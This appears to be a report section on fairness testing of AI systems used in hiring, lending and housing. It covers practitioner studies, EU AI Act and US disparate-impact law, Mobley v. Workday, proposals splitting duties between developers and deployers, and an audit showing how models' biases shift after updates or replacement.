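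Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They found that many teams lacked the demographic data that most fairness methods require. Teams also overlooked some groups they needed to check, and often learned of a problem only when customers complained or journalists reported it.

Neither study can explain why the system cards lack a hiring test, because the tester in a name-swap audit invents the applicants and therefore knows their race and sex. The lack of demographic data matters when checking whether a system that passed its tests treats real people fairly. It affects some groups more than others, because an auditor can sometimes guess a person's sex from a name, or their race from a name and postcode, but has no comparable way to identify people with a disability.

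### Little reason to look

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies to study how teams choose their tests. The teams had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to compare and finding suitable data, and they rarely consulted the people their systems would affect. Because of business priorities, they also tended to put customers ahead of marginalised groups, and pressure to release a product widely made it hard to study each place where people would use it.

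The study covered ten teams at three companies, too few to represent the whole industry, and it predates the current generation of general-purpose models. But its findings are consistent with the system cards. In Anthropic's September card, BBQ takes up about three of more than 200 pages. In the GPT-5.6 card, the section on bias is about one page long, while the section on severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, is nearly 50. Page counts are a crude measure, and severe risks may well deserve more space, but the counts suggest that demographic bias is a low priority in these documents.

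Cost is probably not the reason. At the prices assumed earlier, running all 9,450 questions from Anthropic's 2023 study once would cost about $95, plus the time to correct the faults in them. Publishing the results could cost more. Reporting a racial gap in hiring decisions gives a developer's competitors an advantage and its customers a reason to worry about lawsuits. The developer can avoid both by reporting only BBQ, and a better tool for imagining uses would not change that incentive.

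## What the law asks, and who should do the testing

Developers gain little commercially from publishing fairness results for hiring or lending, so whether anyone tests for these uses may depend on the law. The EU's AI Act bases some duties on what a developer could reasonably have foreseen. US discrimination law mostly concerns what happened, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

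The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. These duties depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the developer intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the developer's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

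Misuse in this sense can be well-meant. If a developer sells a tool for ranking warehouse applicants and a hospital uses it to rank nurses, the hospital is misusing the tool in a way most developers could have foreseen. If the developer had advertised the tool for recruitment in general, ranking nurses would be part of its intended purpose.

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life:

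1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate the risks that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so a biased ranking of nurses belongs in this analysis. But Article 9 also requires developers to test against measures and thresholds suited to the intended purpose. The developer must therefore consider the risk of bias against nurses, though the Act does not clearly require a fairness test for it. A warning in the instructions might be enough if the remaining risk is acceptable. Courts have not settled this yet, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect.

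A developer's usage policy and published research could serve as evidence of what it foresaw. For uses that nobody imagined, step 3 matters most. Once monitoring shows that landlords are asking the system which tenants will pay late, the developer can no longer call that use unforeseeable.

### General-purpose models and changes of purpose

Article 53 sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover methods for detecting bias in the data, where applicable, but Article 53 does not require a fairness test for any particular use.

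Developers of the most capable models have further duties if those models pose a "systemic risk", which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. They must evaluate the models and reduce such risks. Discrimination could qualify in principle, but Raman and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for these models focuses on serious incidents and malfunctions rather than the combined effect of many biased outputs.

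*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer who repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the developer's heavier obligations. For example, a recruitment firm that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool would have to manage the risks itself. Under Article 25, the original developer must cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that foresees a high-risk use can therefore avoid having to help with it by prohibiting such changes.

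Ordinary deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers do not have to.

### Dates in force

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place.

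| Duties | Start |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no developer has to meet the Article 9 duties for a hiring tool. Employers and lenders still have to obey older EU equality laws, which include a rule similar to disparate impact. The characteristics these laws cover vary by area of life, and the laws do not prescribe a test.

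The amendment may make testing easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help teams that lack data on race or disability. But the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

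### Disparate impact by sector in the United States

US law imposes no general duty to test AI for fairness. The closest equivalent is disparate-impact liability, which gives employers and others a reason to check their results. A claimant need not prove that anyone intended or foresaw the disparity. If a hospital uses software that rejects Black nurses at a disproportionately high rate without sufficient justification, the hospital may be liable even if the developer never expected the software to be used to hire nurses.

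In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of this doctrine a low priority and to start removing it from their rules. The effect differs by sector because the doctrine has a firmer legal basis in some than in others.

| Sector | Basis of the claims | Federal retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, which has expressly covered them since 1991 | The EEOC decided in 2025 to close pending disparate-impact charges |
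| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | The housing department moved to withdraw its rule |
| Credit | Mainly a regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The consumer finance regulator moved to remove the doctrine |
| Federally funded programmes, including schools and hospitals | Regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | The Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025 |

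In employment and housing, people can still sue over disparate impact because a statute gives them the right, but they have lost an agency that could investigate and pay for the case. In credit, the doctrine rests more on regulation, so an agency can do more to weaken it. In federally funded programmes, people have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so they depend almost entirely on agencies.

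A lender or school that tested its software only because it feared a federal investigation now has less reason to test. Some state laws increase the incentive. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to such claims. Neither law specifies which uses a developer should test.

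### Colorado's wording on foreseeable discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to doing so. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". But the duty covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". A developer that had sold a tool for warehouse hiring would probably not have owed the nurses this duty, even though the hospital's use was easy to foresee.

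Deployers had a duty of reasonable care without that limit. They also had to assess a system's impact and, after a substantial modification, state whether they had used it as the developer intended. Developers had to document reasonably foreseeable uses, including some that their own duty of care did not cover.

Colorado postponed the 2024 law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 the state appears to have replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and relies more on notices and documentation than on a general duty of care. Anyone with duties in Colorado should check the current statute. A December 2025 federal executive order against state AI laws had criticised the 2024 law's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name.

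### Mobley v. Workday

Existing discrimination law may apply directly to developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a company that sells hiring software to employers. He filed the suit in 2023 and claimed that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

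Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency but could argue that it was an agent. Mobley claimed that employers had handed the software a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims. These rulings let the case proceed but do not establish that Workday discriminated.

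More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It says each customer turns on and configures the three features at issue, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

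One of Workday's arguments shows how hard it is to test from the outside. Workday says the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who sue over rejections will mostly describe rejections. A proper comparison would need rejection rates for all applicants, by group. But the data the plaintiffs obtained do not contain ages, according to Workday, and their expert did not analyse age.

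A win for Mobley would give vendors of hiring software a strong reason to test it. It might do much less to encourage testing of general-purpose models. Workday sells features for comparing applicants with jobs, whereas the developer of a chatbot may not know that an employer has pasted ten CVs into it. It would be harder to argue that the employer had made that developer its agent.

### What Raman and colleagues propose

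The law leaves much of the testing unassigned, so Raman and colleagues divide the work according to what each side can find out. They give developers mostly indirect duties because researchers cannot yet say how training choices affect fairness in a later product. The correlations between general bias scores and bias in particular tasks are weak and conflicting, which supports this reasoning.

They ask developers to study how their own choices affect fairness in later uses. For example, a developer could compare a model before and after fine-tuning to see which biases persist, or test whether its safeguards can be broken. A developer that cannot afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it.

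Developers should also disclose which companies they supply with models, and in which fields. When a hiring product discriminates, the fault may lie in the model, in the deployer's changes to it, or in an unsuitable use. Without a record of who supplied what, the developer and the deployer can blame each other. A regulator could also use the record to spot a model spreading through a sensitive field before anyone complains.

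Deployers should disclose how people use their product, which social groups the users belong to and how the product adapts to each user. They should then test it in context, both before and after release. Raman and colleagues want the tests to use both invented and real data, and both internal and outside testers. They do not think complaints can replace audits, because people may not realise a system has harmed them. A rejected applicant, for instance, rarely learns how the software scored anyone else.

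Some of this information is sensitive. A list of customers can reveal business plans, and a record of users' ethnicity or sexuality can endanger those users. The proposal therefore lets companies give some data only to auditors and agencies. It also sets lighter requirements for small deployers, since heavy paperwork could favour the largest companies.

The proposal is more specific about collecting information than about acting on it, and Raman and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability. A developer could disclose that its model disadvantages a group in hiring and keep selling it for hiring. The disclosure would still help a deployer choose another model or a rejected applicant prove a claim.

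### The case for heavier developer duties

Fairness testing takes less total work when the developer does it than when each customer does. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If each spent one week on the same basic fairness test, together they would spend more than 200 years. The developer could run the test once and publish the result. It can also inspect training data and internal signals that customers cannot see, and compare results across customers.

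A shared flaw also does harm that no single customer can detect. Raman and colleagues warn that one model's biases may affect the same person in job applications, education and housing. Suppose the same qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B. If the employers' errors are independent, fewer than one in 100,000 applicants in either group will be rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, 20% of group A and 30% of group B will be rejected by every employer.

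Each employer would measure the same error rates in both cases, so only someone with data from several employers could tell the cases apart. Real errors would overlap less than this, because employers hire for different jobs and write different prompts, but even a partial overlap could shut some people out of many jobs.

Many experts hold developers responsible for AI risks in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards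 bodies for most of them. The people affected usually received ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable.

These ratings only weakly support the view that developers should do the fairness testing. The experts could give several actors a 5, so a high rating for developers doesn't imply a low one for deployers. The study's definition of responsibility also combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and whether it contributes to the harm. Saeri and colleagues explain the high ratings partly by risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, where a deployer may act too late. With discrimination, however, the deployer often makes the harmful decision.

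### The case for heavier deployer duties

The deployer knows how the system will be used. An employer, for example, knows its applicants, its cutoff and what its managers do with a summary, and it may later learn how the people it hired performed. The developer has to guess all of this. In the hiring experiments, adding a company's details to the prompt widened some models' racial gaps from almost nothing to several percentage points. A developer could test a sample of such prompts, but not every customer's.

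Deployers can also fix problems that developers cannot. A hospital can choose to predict illness instead of cost, and an employer can change its cutoff or stop using the software. If the law made only developers responsible, deployers would have little reason to look for these problems.

However, a deployer may have data on too few people to detect a disparity. Suppose an employer's true selection rates are 20% for one group and 16% for another, a ratio of exactly 0.8. It would need about 1,450 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A firm that hires a dozen people a year will not have that many. It could run a name-swap audit with invented applicants, or pool its records with those of its vendor's other customers, but someone, most obviously the vendor, would have to organise the pooling.

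The strongest arguments for testing by developers and for testing by deployers concern different tests. Developers are better placed to run standard name-swap audits for hiring, lending and other easily foreseen uses, and to look for errors that recur across customers. Deployers are better placed to test their own prompts and cutoffs, and to monitor real decisions. A developer that has banned a use still has useful information about it, which is a reason to doubt the exception in the AI Act.

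### When the audited model changes

Even a thorough test may describe a model that the deployer no longer uses. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one test over 13 months. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from the second round, Anthropic had to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which suggested their sex and origin. Each run had 5,400 answers.

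The first round, in September 2025, included four models. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under exactly the same name. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's results, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Advantage for | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
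| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern changed between the first two rounds (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated each founder's name as one observation. The records from the first round do not show which model answered, so the cause of the change is uncertain. The clearest and most consistent effect, the advantage of an elite university, does not involve a protected attribute.

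A 2025 audit's results for women would still have been roughly right about GPT-4.1 a year later. So "expiry" means the old result may be wrong, and nobody can tell without another test.

Replacing a model can cause larger changes. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor widened this gap to 33 points. Yet among funded founders, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who measured only the amount would have reported a large improvement. The successor also favoured women more strongly, by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.19.

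Deployers may get little warning before a model is retired or replaced. OpenAI and Mistral promised in their documentation to give six months' notice before retiring models of the relevant kind, but they gave only three months in the two cases Facchini could check. (OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety and legal reasons.) In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a list on its website, but not in the model's answers. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

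New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods. Facchini recommends that a change of model trigger a new audit, however recent the last one. Developers would have to announce changes and identify the model version in every response. Deployers would use a fixed version where possible, keep their prompts and test again when the version changes. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale but, on Facchini's reading, does not require the underlying model's supplier to announce changes. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes.

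A single retest may not show whether a model has changed. Between September and October 2026, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although its name and settings had not changed. Facchini had run the test only once in each month and could not tell whether the model had changed or the results varied from run to run. A deployer that repeats the test several times at the start will know how much variation to expect.
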